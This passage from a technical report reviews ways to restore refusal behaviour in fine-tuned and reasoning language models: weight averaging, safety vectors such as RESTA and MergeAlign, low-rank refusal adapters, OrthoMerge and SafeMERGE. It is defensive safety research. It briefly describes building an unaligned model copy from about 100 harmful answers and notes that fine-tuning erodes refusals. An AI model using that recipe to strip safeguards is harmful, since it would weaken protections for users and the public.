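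Lan and colleagues expected that distances this large might put a loss barrier between the models, but they found no collapse along the line between them. They tested averages on three mathematics competitions (AIME24, AIME25 and the harder HMMT25), on GPQA and on creative writing. They note that Qwen's developers did not make the thinking models by simply training the instruct models further. The sibling formula therefore probably describes these averages better than the predecessor formula.

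Their λ is the thinking model's share, so again α = 1−λ. A small donor share did not harm reasoning and sometimes improved it. The 4-billion-parameter average at α = 0.2 and the 30-billion-parameter average at α = 0.3 were both more accurate than the thinking model and used fewer tokens. Some of that advantage may be luck, because the competitions have few problems and the best of several averages tends to look better than it is.

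Between α = 0.3 and α = 0.4, accuracy and token use both fell steeply, and beyond that they changed slowly. Lan and colleagues went over this stretch again in steps of 0.01, with 20 repeats at each step. For the 30-billion pair, most of the thinking model's advantage disappeared at these points:

| Benchmark | Donor share α at which the advantage disappeared |
|---|---|
| HMMT25 (hardest) | about 0.31 |
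| AIME25 | 0.35 to 0.39 |
| AIME24 (easiest) | 0.37 to 0.40 |

Performance on the hardest problems declined first. A developer who checked only AIME24 might choose α = 0.36 without noticing that the model had lost most of its advantage on HMMT25.

Part of the fall is probably because the model no longer writes a reasoning trace, as in the averaged Qwen3-4B models that Yang, Si and colleagues tested. Lan and colleagues also found stray reasoning tags and mixed response styles in some averaged models. These lowered the models' creative-writing scores, even though human readers saw no loss in the writing itself. Stray tags could also distort a safety test if its script uses tags to separate the trace from the answer.

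The position of the drop is unlikely to be the same for every pair. *GRIP* (2026) reports that the developers of Kimi k1.5 averaged models specialized in long and short reasoning with equal weights. According to *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, the result was only slightly worse than the long-reasoning model and used tokens more efficiently. For the Qwen3 pairs, equal weighting (α = 0.5) is well past the drop. The survey also reports that merging works less well at some sizes. It was hard to give models of about 1.5 billion parameters long reasoning through a merge, and hard to balance accuracy against length at 14 and 32 billion.

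The choice of merging method seems to matter less than the strength of the merge. Lan and colleagues reached this conclusion after comparing seven established methods, most of which traded accuracy against length in about the same way. Even three arbitrary schemes that they made up for the comparison gave working models.

To explain these results, Lan and colleagues suggest that averaging approximates going back to an earlier checkpoint in the training that turns a direct model into a thinking one. A small α would then undo the last part of training, which had made answers longer without making them more accurate. If they are right, whether averaging can repair safety would depend on when reasoning training weakens refusals. A small α would undo damage done late in training, but undoing earlier damage would mean losing most of the reasoning too. However, the explanation is only an analogy.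 Lan and colleagues concede that it has no rigorous mathematical basis, and the Qwen3 thinking models were not trained along the path it assumes.

None of their five benchmarks measured safety. Research on merging instruct and thinking models has mostly aimed to shorten reasoning. *Don't Overthink It* (2025), another survey, reports cuts of up to 55% in average response length with no loss of quality. There are some measurements of both safety and reasoning for averages of DeepSeek-R1 distillations with safety-tuned models, but the Qwen3 sweep does not show whether refusals return before or after α reaches 0.3.

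A developer also can't assume that refusals would change at the same α as accuracy. *The CoT Encyclopedia* (2025) examines averages of a model trained on multiple-choice questions and one trained on free-form questions. Most features of their reasoning style changed smoothly as the mix changed. But on one benchmark, several features crossed over when the two models were mixed about equally, and on MATH-500 nearly all of them changed dramatically.

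### A sweep with safety tests

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* included safety-related tests in its sweep, which averaged ordinary instruct models with their own base models. The base weights θ_B replace θ_R, so the average is (1−α)θ_B + αθ_S. Higher scores are safer on ToxiGen, while lower scores are safer on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge.

| α (instruct share) | Gemma-3-12B ToxiGen | Gemma-3-12B WMDP | Qwen-2.5-7B ToxiGen | Qwen-2.5-7B WMDP |
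|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (instruct) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

WMDP scores hardly changed, which makes sense if averaging leaves a model's knowledge mostly intact, but ToxiGen scores fell sharply. A base share of 10% removed about two-thirds of the Gemma instruct model's ToxiGen advantage over its base, and all of Qwen's. In the study's main set of Gemma merges, the same share left instruction-following almost unchanged, at 76.2% against 77.1%, so a value of α that barely affects one behaviour can nearly eliminate another.

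These results look much worse than those of Farn and colleagues, probably because the two formulas shrink different updates. Averaging towards the base shrinks the whole instruction-tuning update, including the safety training. Farn and colleagues' averages kept the predecessor at full strength and shrank only a small later update. Repairing a reasoning model with its true predecessor is closer to their case, although the reasoning update is much larger.

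The study also claims that any merge between a base and an instruct model is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone", but its own scores don't support this. All nine Qwen averages scored below the Qwen base on ToxiGen (57.8 to 59.3, against 60.3), and all nine Gemma averages scored above the Gemma base on WMDP (57.2 to 58.8, against 56.2). The gaps are small and have no error bars, so they don't show that the averages are more dangerous, but they do mean the claim can't be treated as a guarantee.

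The claim rests on the argument that the base model is already public, so a merge adds no new risk. This argument concerns what malicious users can already obtain and doesn't establish how the merged model will behave. A merge can also be more capable than its base without being any safer. At α = 0.5, the Gemma average had practically the same ToxiGen score as the base, but it followed instructions correctly 47.5% of the time, against 19.4% for the base. A model that is equally likely to produce harmful text and better at following instructions is arguably more dangerous. Neither ToxiGen nor WMDP measures refusal of harmful requests, which is the behaviour a repair is meant to restore.

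The study recommends α = 0.5 as a simple default that works well across its accuracy benchmarks, but at that value the averaged Gemma model had lost essentially all of the instruct model's advantage on ToxiGen.

### Choosing α

No value of α is safe to assume, so a developer has to search for one and should decide in advance how much reasoning loss is acceptable. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) used a similar limit for ordinary instruct models. It averaged each model with a version trained to resist attacks, and took the largest donor share up to 0.5 that kept accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, within 0.05 of the original. This gave 0.5 for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-7B but only 0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. The first two models reached the maximum share allowed, so the accuracy limit may not have constrained them. For a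 reasoning model, the developer should measure accuracy on problems hard enough to need long reasoning.

A reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. Measure θ_R and θ_S under the same conditions on hard reasoning problems, harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.
2. Write down a reasoning floor before building any merge, for example no more than three points below θ_R on the hardest benchmark. Set a limit on over-refusal as well, and a target for the unsafe rate.
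3. Put aside some harmful and harmless prompts for the final check, preferably from datasets that play no part in the search.
4. Build averages at α = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. Test each one on the remaining prompts, and record the length of its answers and how often it writes a trace.
5. Discard every average that falls below the floor or refuses too many harmless requests. Of those left, take the one with the lowest unsafe rate, and if two are practically tied, take the smaller α.
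6. Run the chosen model once on the prompts put aside in step 3.

If the best average in step 5 is next to one that fell below the floor, it makes sense to try a few values in between. The Qwen3 models went from strong to much weaker reasoning when α changed by just 0.1, so a coarse grid can miss the best point. Using a finer grid everywhere is usually wasteful, because computing an average takes little compute but testing it means generating thousands of long traces.

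Score differences smaller than the measurement error are also a poor basis for choosing between averages. For an unsafe rate p measured on n independent prompts, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). With a true rate of 10% and 330 prompts, that is about 1.7 percentage points, so a one-point difference between neighbouring values of α means very little. Reasoning scores are noisier still. A model that solves 80% of the 30 problems on AIME24 has a standard error of about 7 points in a single run, more than twice the margin of a three-point floor. Repeated runs average out the randomness of sampling, but 30 problems are still a small sample of what the model might face, so the floor should be measured on a larger set of hard problems.

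The separate final check is needed because the search favours models that score well by luck. Suppose five averaged models all have a true unsafe rate of 10%, and a developer measures each on its own set of 330 prompts. The lowest measurement will be about 8% on average, so the selected model will look safer than it is. Using the same prompts for all five correlates the errors, which reduces this bias but does not remove it.

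If the chosen model fails the final check and the developer picks another α, the next check needs fresh prompts because the old ones have influenced the choice of α. If no average meets both the reasoning floor and the safety target, the developer should reject them all rather than lower the floor after seeing the results.

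## Adding a safety vector

Averaging restores safety by removing part of the reasoning update. Adding a safety vector v, a weight difference meant to encode refusal behavior, tries to restore safety without that loss. The repaired weights are θ_R + λv, which keeps the full reasoning update in θ_R, and λ can exceed 1.

Averaging weights also adds a vector to the reasoning model, because (1−α)θ_R + αθ_S equals θ_R + α(θ_S − θ_R). But that vector points from the reasoning model θ_R to the donor θ_S, so it always includes the reverse of what reasoning training added. A safety vector comes from a different pair of models, which ideally differ only in safety.

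### Interference in the two-weight example

In the imaginary model with one weight for reasoning and one for safety, reasoning training moved the weights from (0, 2) to (3, 1). Averaging the new weights equally with the predecessor's adds half of (−3, 1) and gives (1.5, 1.5). If the developer instead has a pure safety vector, v = (0, 2), adding half of it gives (3, 2), which restores all the lost safety without reducing reasoning.

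Suppose the training that taught refusals also taught the model to answer briefly, which conflicts with long reasoning. The vector is then v = (−1, 2), and adding half of it gives (2.5, 2). Safety recovers as before, but the model loses half a unit of reasoning. This loss is called interference, and it occurs because part of the vector changes weights that reasoning depends on.

| λ | Adding λ(0, 2) | Adding λ(−1, 2) |
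|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| 0.25 | (3, 1.5) | (2.75, 1.5) |
| 0.5 | (3, 2) | (2.5, 2) |
| 1 | (3, 3) | (2, 3) |
| 1.5 | (3, 4) | (1.5, 4) |

Even the interfering vector can work better than averaging. If the model needs a first weight of at least 2 to solve hard problems and a second weight of at least 1.4 to refuse, no average with the predecessor meets both conditions, but adding λ(−1, 2) does for any λ from 0.2 to 1.

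The table also shows that a safety vector can push the safety weight past the predecessor's 2, which averaging with the predecessor can't do. A model at (3, 4) may refuse many harmless requests, even though its reasoning weight is intact.

In a real network, a developer can't tell by inspecting v which of its entries affect refusal, so they have to test the repaired model to find out how much v interferes with reasoning.

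### Three ways to obtain the vector

| Vector | Checkpoints needed | Data and training | What it carries besides refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model minus an unaligned copy, θ_S − θ_U | θ_S only; the developer makes θ_U from it | Harmful questions with harmful answers (about 100 can be enough), and a short fine-tuning run | The reverse of whatever else the harmful examples taught, such as their style and format |
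| Aligned model minus its base, θ_S − θ_B | θ_S and θ_B | None | All of instruction tuning, including the chat format, general helpfulness and a habit of answering without a long trace |
| Safety update trained on the reasoning model itself | θ_R only | Harmful requests with refusals, and a short fine-tuning run | The wording and trace style of the training refusals, and often over-refusal |

The first two methods require donor models that match θ_R in shape, tokens and lineage. The third avoids those checks because its vector starts from θ_R, but it is the only one that always requires training the reasoning model itself. The first also requires training, but only of a copy of the donor, and a developer can then add the resulting vector to any number of related models.

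The first method creates an unaligned copy, θ_U, that is trained to help with harmful requests. The developer needs to keep this copy private or delete it after the subtraction.

### RESTA

The use of safety vectors as a repair goes back to RESTA ("restoring safety through task arithmetic"). Ilharco and colleagues had earlier found that adding or subtracting task vectors could strengthen or weaken particular abilities. Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024) adapted this method in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* and tested RESTA on ordinary fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, not on long-reasoning models. RESTA later became a baseline for layer-by-layer merging.

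Bhardwaj and colleagues considered the difference between the aligned model and its base, but rejected it because alignment training usually teaches helpfulness and harmlessness together. They made an unaligned copy instead:

1. They wrote CATQA, a set of 550 harmful questions in 11 categories, with the help of an unaligned language model.
2. They fine-tuned a model on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions in English, and collected its answers to the CATQA questions.
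3. GPT-4 labelled the answers, and the team sampled 100 questions that had received unsafe ones, spread across the categories.
4. They trained the aligned Llama-2 model, θ_S, on those 100 questions and answers to get θ_U.
5. They subtracted to get v = θ_S − θ_U.

They repeated the last two steps to make one vector for models fine-tuned with low-rank adapters and another for models with all weights fine-tuned. For each fine-tuning method, they used the same vector for every task.

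The argument for adding v is a short piece of algebra. Suppose that fine-tuning adds a useful change t and removes an amount μ of the safety vector, so the fine-tuned model is θ_S + t − μv. Adding λv gives

θ_S + t − (μ − λ)v.

If λ = μ, the damage disappears and the useful change remains. A smaller λ repairs part of the damage, and a larger one overshoots. (Bhardwaj and colleagues write λ for the damage and γ for the multiplier.)

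The algebra assumes that fine-tuning damaged safety along v, which may not be true. A developer who has the true predecessor can check by computing the least-squares estimate of μ, which is −(θ_R − θ_S)·v / ‖v‖². An estimate near zero would mean that v doesn't undo the damage. Adding v might still make the model refuse more, but it would be a new change on top of the old one, and there would be less reason to expect the model to keep its reasoning ability.

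### What the vector restored

The team fine-tuned Llama-2 on five tasks: following instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, writing code, and solving grade-school math. They added half of the vector (λ = 0.5) in every case and used GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives unsafe rates in percent, averaged over the five tasks. DARE is an extra step that randomly drops part of the fine-tuning update.

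| Model | CATQA | HarmfulQA | AdversarialQA | DangerousQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-2 | 2.18 | 1.53 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Adapter fine-tuning | 33.57 | 18.21 | 29.74 | 7.83 |
| + vector | 13.22 | 5.85 | 10.28 | 2.46 |
| + vector and DARE | 12.17 | 5.44 | 8.58 | 1.41 |
| Full fine-tuning | 22.16 | 10.60 | 12.03 | 4.84 |
| + vector | 4.68 | 1.54 | 2.59 | 0.65 |
| + vector and DARE | 4.34 | 2.16 | 2.48 | 0.87 |

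On CATQA, the complete method cut the unsafe rate from 33.57% to 12.17% after adapter fine-tuning and from 22.16% to 4.34% after full fine-tuning. These are the best-known figures for RESTA, but CATQA is a weak test of it because the 100 questions used to make the vector came from the same set. The other three benchmarks provide better evidence. Unsafe rates fell by similar proportions on them, so the vector's effect extends beyond the questions used to make it.

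After adapter fine-tuning, the models' results varied widely around the averages. The code model had the highest unsafe rate on CATQA, at 46.39%, and still gave harmful answers to 20.15% of the questions after the complete repair. The mathematics model's unsafe rate fell from 31.07% to 11.15%.

The vector was also less effective at restoring refusals in languages other than English, perhaps because it came from English questions and answers. On a Vietnamese translation of CATQA, adding it after adapter fine-tuning lowered the unsafe rate from 53.59% to 27.39%, compared with 10.20% for the original model. On a Chinese translation, the rate fell from 55.13% to 37.78%, compared with 15.32% for the original. A developer who tested only in English would miss this difference.

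Bhardwaj and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, though a vector that pushes the model away from answering could easily increase it. GPT-4 declined to label some answers, and they excluded those from the rates.

### The task cost

Adding the vector reportedly lowered task performance by an average of about 2.41% after adapter fine-tuning and 0.47% after full fine-tuning. These are relative falls, so a drop from 50 points to 49 counts as 2%. The largest fall was 7.7%, on code after adapter fine-tuning, where the share of HumanEval problems solved dropped from 15.85% to 14.63%. HumanEval has 164 problems, so this is a difference of two problems.

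The unsafe rates of 12.17% and 4.34% are for the version of the method with DARE, while the quoted drops in task performance, 2.41% and 0.47%, are for the version without it. Calculated from the scores with DARE, the drops are about 2.7% and 1.1%, which are still small.

Adding the safety vector without DARE left the GSM8K mathematics score at 26.38% for the adapter-fine-tuned model and raised it slightly, from 31.39% to 31.84%, for the fully fine-tuned model. A safety vector therefore need not reduce accuracy on problems with short worked solutions. Competition problems that take thousands of tokens of reasoning are a much harder test because the model has many more chances to make a mistake.

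The team varied λ for one model, the adapter model fine-tuned on Chinese instructions. Its task score stayed close to the original up to λ = 1, by which point it was as safe as Llama-2, so half the vector was probably too little for that model. A developer can search for λ the same way as for α, but should go past 1 only while closely checking how the model responds to harmless requests.

### DARE

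DARE, short for "drop and rescale", comes from work by Yu and colleagues on merging ordinary fine-tuned models. RESTA applies it to the fine-tuning update, not the safety vector. Each entry x of the update becomes 0 with probability p and x/(1−p) otherwise. With p = 0.3, the value Bhardwaj and colleagues used, DARE zeroes 30% of the entries on average and multiplies the rest by about 1.43.

The rescaling keeps each entry the same on average, since (1−p) · x/(1−p) = x. Yu and colleagues found that they could drop more than 90% of an ordinary fine-tuning update with little effect on task performance. This suggests that the information in such an update is spread over many entries, so a random sample of them is enough.

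DARE alone did little for safety. It lowered the average CATQA unsafe rate from 33.57% to 31.50% after adapter fine-tuning and from 22.16% to 22.02% after full fine-tuning. Combined with the vector, it helped on all four tests after adapter fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning, it helped on two tests and hurt on the other two, each time by less than a point.

Rescaling preserves each entry on average, so it also preserves the update's average overlap with v, and the damage along v is no smaller. The update also gets longer, by about 20% at p = 0.3, because rescaling adds more to its length than dropping removes. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that dropping entries leaves more room for the safety vector to act, but that can't be the whole explanation.

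DARE is riskier for a reasoning model than for one with ordinary fine-tuning. The noise it adds to each entry of the weight update is proportional to the entry's size, and Lan and colleagues' measurements on Qwen3 showed that reasoning training can move the weights much further than ordinary fine-tuning. After applying DARE to a reasoning update, a developer should test the model on hard problems before adding any safety vector.

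### MergeAlign

MergeAlign uses the second kind of vector, the aligned model minus its base. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, designed it for domain experts, models that other developers have trained further on the texts of one field. They add the expert's update and the alignment update to the common base:

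θ_B + (θ_R − θ_B) + (θ_S − θ_B) = θ_R + (θ_S − θ_B),

with the domain expert in the place of θ_R. This is the safety-vector formula with λ = 1.

The paper's main experts were a medical and a financial model built from the Llama-3-8B base, and the donor was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. None of the three is a long-reasoning model. Automated judges labeled answers to 3,021 prompts from BeaverTails and 659 red-team prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers. The paper gives the share of safe answers, which this report converts to the share of unsafe ones.

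| Model | BeaverTails unsafe rate | Red-team unsafe rate | Average domain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expert | 32.20 | 70.26 | 61.37 |
| Medical expert + vector | 0.33 | 1.67 | 61.33 |
| Financial expert | 20.30 | 47.05 | 74.47 |
| Financial expert + vector | 0.30 | 2.13 | 74.07 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.70 | 1.22 | 58.07 (medical), 70.84 (financial) |

The merged models were about as safe as the donor and kept nearly all of the experts' average scores. Merging took three to four minutes on one GPU. The team also trained the medical expert directly on 7,000 human preference comparisons, after which its BeaverTails unsafe rate was 18.54% using an adapter and 10.45% using all the weights. This comparison slightly favors merging, because the donor had already received all of Meta's alignment training, while the directly trained expert had only a small public dataset.

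The average domain scores also hide changes on individual tests. The financial expert's score on classifying the sentiment of financial phrases rose from 65.56 to 74.32, but its score on ConvFinQA, which requires calculations from financial reports over several turns, fell from 74.42 to 67.58. This was the largest drop among the five financial tests, and ConvFinQA is the one most like a reasoning task.

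MergeAlign worked better at full strength than at multipliers below 1, whereas RESTA used λ = 0.5. The two-weight example suggests why. An expert built from an unaligned base is like the sibling at (3, 0), which needs all of (0, 2) to reach the donor's safety. A model fine-tuned from an aligned predecessor is like (3, 1) and needs only half of that vector. For such a model, adding λ(θ_S − θ_B) would also scale the entire instruction-tuning update, including everything in it besides refusal, to 1 + λ times its original size.

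Thakkar and colleagues also added the vector from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to two specialist models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The code model became safer and lost little of its skill. The mathematics model became less safe and worse at mathematics, which is the most worrying result for reasoning models. Dropping half of the vector's entries with DARE before merging gave better safety and mathematics results than the plain merge, but did not restore the model's mathematical ability.

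They suspect that mathematics depends on core reasoning abilities that are very sensitive to weight changes. Another possible cause is that the models are poorly matched, since the mathematics model had extra pretraining. That would help explain why safety also fell, which the first explanation does not. Either explanation suggests that the obvious safety vector for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B may also fail, because that vector failed on this mathematics model, from which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained.

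### Training the vector on the reasoning model

The most direct evidence on long-reasoning models comes from the third kind of vector, an update trained on the model itself. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained refusals into DeepSeek's 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen distillations, and later into the 8-billion-parameter Llama one. None of the three has a safety-aligned predecessor, but this kind of vector doesn't require one.

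In this route, the developer first trains an update and then adds it to the weights. The result has the form θ_R + λv, so this route belongs in this section, but a developer who wants to avoid training altogether can't use it.

A low-rank adapter leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged during training and learns an update

ΔW = sBA,

where W has d rows and k columns, B is d × r, A is r × k, and s is a fixed scale. The rank r limits how many independent directions the update can use. At rank 1, a matrix with 4,000 rows and 16,000 columns needs only 20,000 trained numbers, against 64 million for a full update. After training, W + ΔW replaces W. The updates of all the matrices together make up v, with λ = 1.

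Xue and Mirzasoleiman followed the set-up of the safety tax experiment and used the same DirectRefusal data. They trained rank-1 adapters for ten passes through the data, attaching them only to the MLP layers, which process each token separately. For comparison, they trained all the weights for five passes. The adapter runs used two GPUs for the smaller models and four for the 14-billion-parameter model, half as many as full fine-tuning.

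They measured safety on StrongReject, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge, and later also on BeaverTails. They measured reasoning on AIME24, GPQA and two sets of programming problems, averaging accuracy over eight samples per question. They evaluated a checkpoint after every pass.

Full fine-tuning made the models safe but less accurate, as Huang and colleagues had found. The adapters avoided most of that loss. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the best adapter checkpoints were at least as accurate as the unrepaired model on every task, but scored about 0.03 lower on safety than the fully fine-tuned model, on a scale from 0 to 1. With adapters, the 14-billion-parameter model was as safe as with full fine-tuning, but slightly but consistently less accurate than the unrepaired model.

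"Best" here means the best of ten checkpoints on the same benchmarks, which somewhat inflates the adapters' results. But full fine-tuning also had five checkpoints to choose from, and the gap between the two methods looks too large to be due to chance.

Rank-1 adapters were enough. On the 14-billion-parameter model, reasoning got slightly worse as the rank rose from 1 to 8 and clearly worse by 64, where safety was also worse. Attaching adapters only to the up-projection, the matrix that widens the hidden state inside each MLP layer, worked as well as attaching them to the whole MLP layer, and better on the programming problems. Adapters on 16 middle layers did nearly as well as adapters on all layers, and better than adapters on early or late layers.

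### Support from ordinary models

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reported a similar comparison for models without long reasoning in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*. They trained three instruction-tuned models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) paired with safe responses, once using an adapter and once updating all the weights.

| Model | WildJailbreak unsafe rate: original | Adapter | All weights | MATH-500 accuracy: original | Adapter | All weights |
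|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.05 | 7.80 | 0.05 | 71.2 | 70.2 | 60.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.30 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 45.8 | 45.6 | 32.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.70 | 7.15 | 0.00 | 10.0 | 12.6 | 0.4 |

Adapters gave most of the safety improvement with a small fraction of the loss in mathematics. However, the Mistral model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 56.81 to 53.36. Safety also depended on the training objective. When the team trained the Qwen adapter on pairs of better and worse responses instead of on refusals alone, the model's unsafe rate fell only to 29.40%.

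The team also trained adapters in sequence, as a developer might after each round of attacks on a deployed model. Three rounds on different jailbreak types brought the Qwen model's WildJailbreak rate to 32.55%, then 21.70%, then 14.55%, while MATH-500 accuracy fell from 71.2% to 70.2%. Developers can therefore build a safety vector in stages, at least on ordinary models and over three rounds.

### What the refusal data adds

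The data used to train a vector can make a model refuse more than the developer wants. *ThinkSafe* (2026) gives scores for four Qwen3 reasoning models with adapters trained on DirectRefusal. The 1.7-billion-parameter model refused 61.60% of the harmless lookalike requests in XSTest, and this rate ranged from 32.00% to 83.60% across the four models. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to only 5.75% of the harmful requests in StrongReject, but to 38.54% of those in HarmBench and 35.75% of the prompts in WildJailbreak.

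These adapters had rank 32 and were applied to attention matrices, so the figures may not carry over to rank-1 updates in the MLP layers. They do show that a single safety test can be misleading, since a model can look almost completely safe on StrongReject while still answering a third of harmful requests from other sets and refusing most harmless ones that sound suspicious. Every DirectRefusal example pairs a request with the same short trace, so a model trained on this dataset gets no practice in telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

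### Why a low-rank update might spare reasoning

Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that full fine-tuning changed the 14-billion-parameter model in many directions. They measured this with the stable rank, which is the sum of an update's squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. (Singular values are the strengths of the separate directions that make up a matrix.) The stable rank was between about 40 and 100 in most layers, although other research suggests that refusal depends on very few directions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that the changes in other directions mostly interfere with reasoning.

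They support this with a simplified linear model that they can solve exactly. A single matrix W turns an input into an output. Each task has its own set of input directions that matter, and everything outside them is noise. The directions for reasoning are at right angles to those for safety, and W starts at the ideal reasoning solution, Θ_R.

During safety training, the reasoning directions contain only noise, so the training loss falls whenever the model stops responding to them. Full fine-tuning, run to its optimum, ends at the ideal safety solution, Θ_S, with nothing left of Θ_R. An update of rank r can change only r directions. At the optimum, it spends some number q of them on learning safety and the other r − q on erasing reasoning:

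W = Θ_S^(q) + Θ_R − Θ_R^(r−q).

Here the superscript is the number of a matrix's strongest directions that are kept. If safety needs only one direction, and learning it lowers the loss more than erasing the strongest reasoning direction would, a rank-1 update learns all of safety and erases no reasoning. A rank-64 update would use its other 63 directions to erase reasoning.

This matches the finding that reasoning got worse as the rank rose. But the model has only one matrix, the two tasks are assumed to be separate, and training runs until no improvement is possible. Actual adapter training stops after a few passes and may never erase much. The argument explains how low rank could protect reasoning, but it doesn't prove that this happens in the distilled models.

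### Overlap and OrthoMerge

If the low-rank update is gentle because it stays out of the way of the reasoning weights, it should overlap with them less than a full update does. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured this on the 14-billion-parameter model, using a rank-4 adapter on both the attention and MLP layers so that it changed the same parts of the network as full fine-tuning. One of their measures is

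‖WᵀΔW‖ / (‖W‖‖ΔW‖),

which is small when the update writes its output into directions that the original matrix seldom uses. A second gives the share of the update's length that lies within the 16 strongest output directions of W. Two more do the same for the input directions, from which a matrix reads.

On all four measures, the adapter overlapped less than full fine-tuning in most types of layer, though the difference was sometimes small. Mou and colleagues give much the same explanation for their instruction-tuned models, whose safety updates were largely at right angles to the original weights.

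The natural next step is to remove the remaining overlap. Adding an overlap penalty during training made no significant difference at any strength they tried. OrthoMerge removes it afterwards, when the developer folds the update into the weights. It finds the 64 strongest output directions of W, collected in a matrix U, and the 64 strongest input directions, collected in V, and replaces the update with

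λ(I − UUᵀ)ΔW(I − VVᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The bracketed terms delete whatever part of the update lies in those directions. In the two-weight example, this amounts to deleting the first entry of (−1, 2), which leaves the pure safety vector (0, 2).

The deletion does not reduce safety in the example, but in the real model, with λ = 1, it lowered safety scores. The team had to scale up the rest of the update to compensate. Some of the refusal behaviour evidently depended on the same strong directions that the original model relied on, so safety and reasoning were less separable than the theory assumes.

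With the scaling, OrthoMerge gave a better balance of safety and accuracy than the plain adapter on AIME24 and GPQA. It was slightly better on one programming test and slightly worse on the other. Xue and Mirzasoleiman call the gains "modest yet inconsistent". They also tried several values of λ and reported the best combinations, which biases the comparison in OrthoMerge's favour. The plain rank-1 adapter is the better starting point, and OrthoMerge is worth trying only if the adapter has reduced reasoning ability more than the developer can accept.

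## Restricting the merge to selected layers or weights

Averaging uses a single coefficient, α, for every weight in the model, and adding a safety vector likewise uses a single multiplier, λ. This is crude, because neither reasoning training nor safety training changes every part of a network equally. A coefficient large enough to restore refusals when applied to one layer may only disturb reasoning when applied to another.

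In the imaginary model with two weights, an equal average of the reasoning model, (3, 1), and its predecessor, (0, 2), gives (1.5, 1.5). A developer who knew that only the second weight affected safety could instead copy that weight alone from the predecessor. The result would be (3, 2), which restores all the safety without losing any reasoning.

For a safety vector v, a selective repair has the form

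θ_R + λ(m ⊙ v),

where m is a mask, a list with one entry per weight that is 1 where the developer wants the change and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. A layer-wise method gives every weight in a layer the same mask value.

Choosing m is difficult because a model with 32 layers has more than four billion possible sets of layers, and far more sets of single weights, which is too many to test. Developers have to rank layers or weights by a score that is quick to compute, such as the direction or size of each change, or the loss's sensitivity to it. A selective merge works only if ranking by that score selects the right layers or weights.

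### SafeMERGE

*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) uses direction to choose which layers to merge. The method starts with a safety-aligned model that a developer has fine-tuned on a harmless task using low-rank adapters. The donor is a second copy of the aligned model, with an adapter trained on harmful requests paired with safe responses. The team trained donors on 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 examples from a public dataset and kept the least harmful one. The same donor can repair models fine-tuned on any number of tasks.

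For each layer, let ΔW be the task adapter's update and ΔW_safe the donor's. The method has four steps:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the aligned model's to get V = W_S − W_B. This difference represents alignment in that layer.
2. Compute C = VVᵀ/‖V‖. Multiplying an update by C emphasizes the output directions that alignment changed most and shrinks the others. Djuhera and colleagues call this a projection onto the safety subspace.
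3. Compute the cosine between the update and its projection, ρ = cos(ΔW, CΔW).
4. If ρ is at least a threshold τ, leave the layer alone. If it is lower, replace the update with (1−α)ΔW + αΔW_safe.

(In the paper, α is the task adapter's share. Here it is the donor's, as elsewhere.)

Suppose alignment changed only the first of a layer's two outputs. An update of (4, 3) then projects to a multiple of (4, 0), and the cosine between the update and its projection is 0.8. For an update of (3, 4), the cosine is 0.6. With τ = 0.7, SafeMERGE would keep the first update and merge the second with the donor's update.

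Raising τ merges more layers, which improves safety and lowers task accuracy. The best threshold was 0.65 for Qwen-2, 0.7 for Llama-2 and 0.75 for Llama-3.1. At these thresholds, the method merged 28 layers in Llama-2, 29 in Llama-3.1 and 34 in the Qwen models. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter models have only 28 transformer layers, so "layer" here probably means a single weight matrix with an adapter.

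### What the cosine test can't detect

According to Djuhera and colleagues, SafeMERGE merges a layer when its update is sufficiently orthogonal or opposed to the safety direction. But the formula can't identify opposed updates, because reversing the sign of ΔW also reverses the sign of CΔW and leaves the cosine unchanged. In the example, updates of (−4, 3) and (4, 3) both score 0.8. An update that exactly undid alignment, ΔW = −V, would score as high as one that doubled it.

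The algebra behind RESTA assumes that fine-tuning damages safety by moving the weights backwards along a safety vector. Such damage could pass SafeMERGE's test, because the score measures the extent to which fine-tuning changed the same outputs as alignment did, not whether the change was for the better.

V is the difference between an aligned model and its base, so it also contains changes from instruction tuning that are unrelated to safety. The score also depends on how evenly alignment spread its changes across output directions. If alignment had changed every direction by the same amount, C would be a multiple of the identity matrix and every update would score exactly 1. A threshold that works for one model family may therefore select nothing, or nearly everything, in another.

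### How SafeMERGE compares with whole-model repairs

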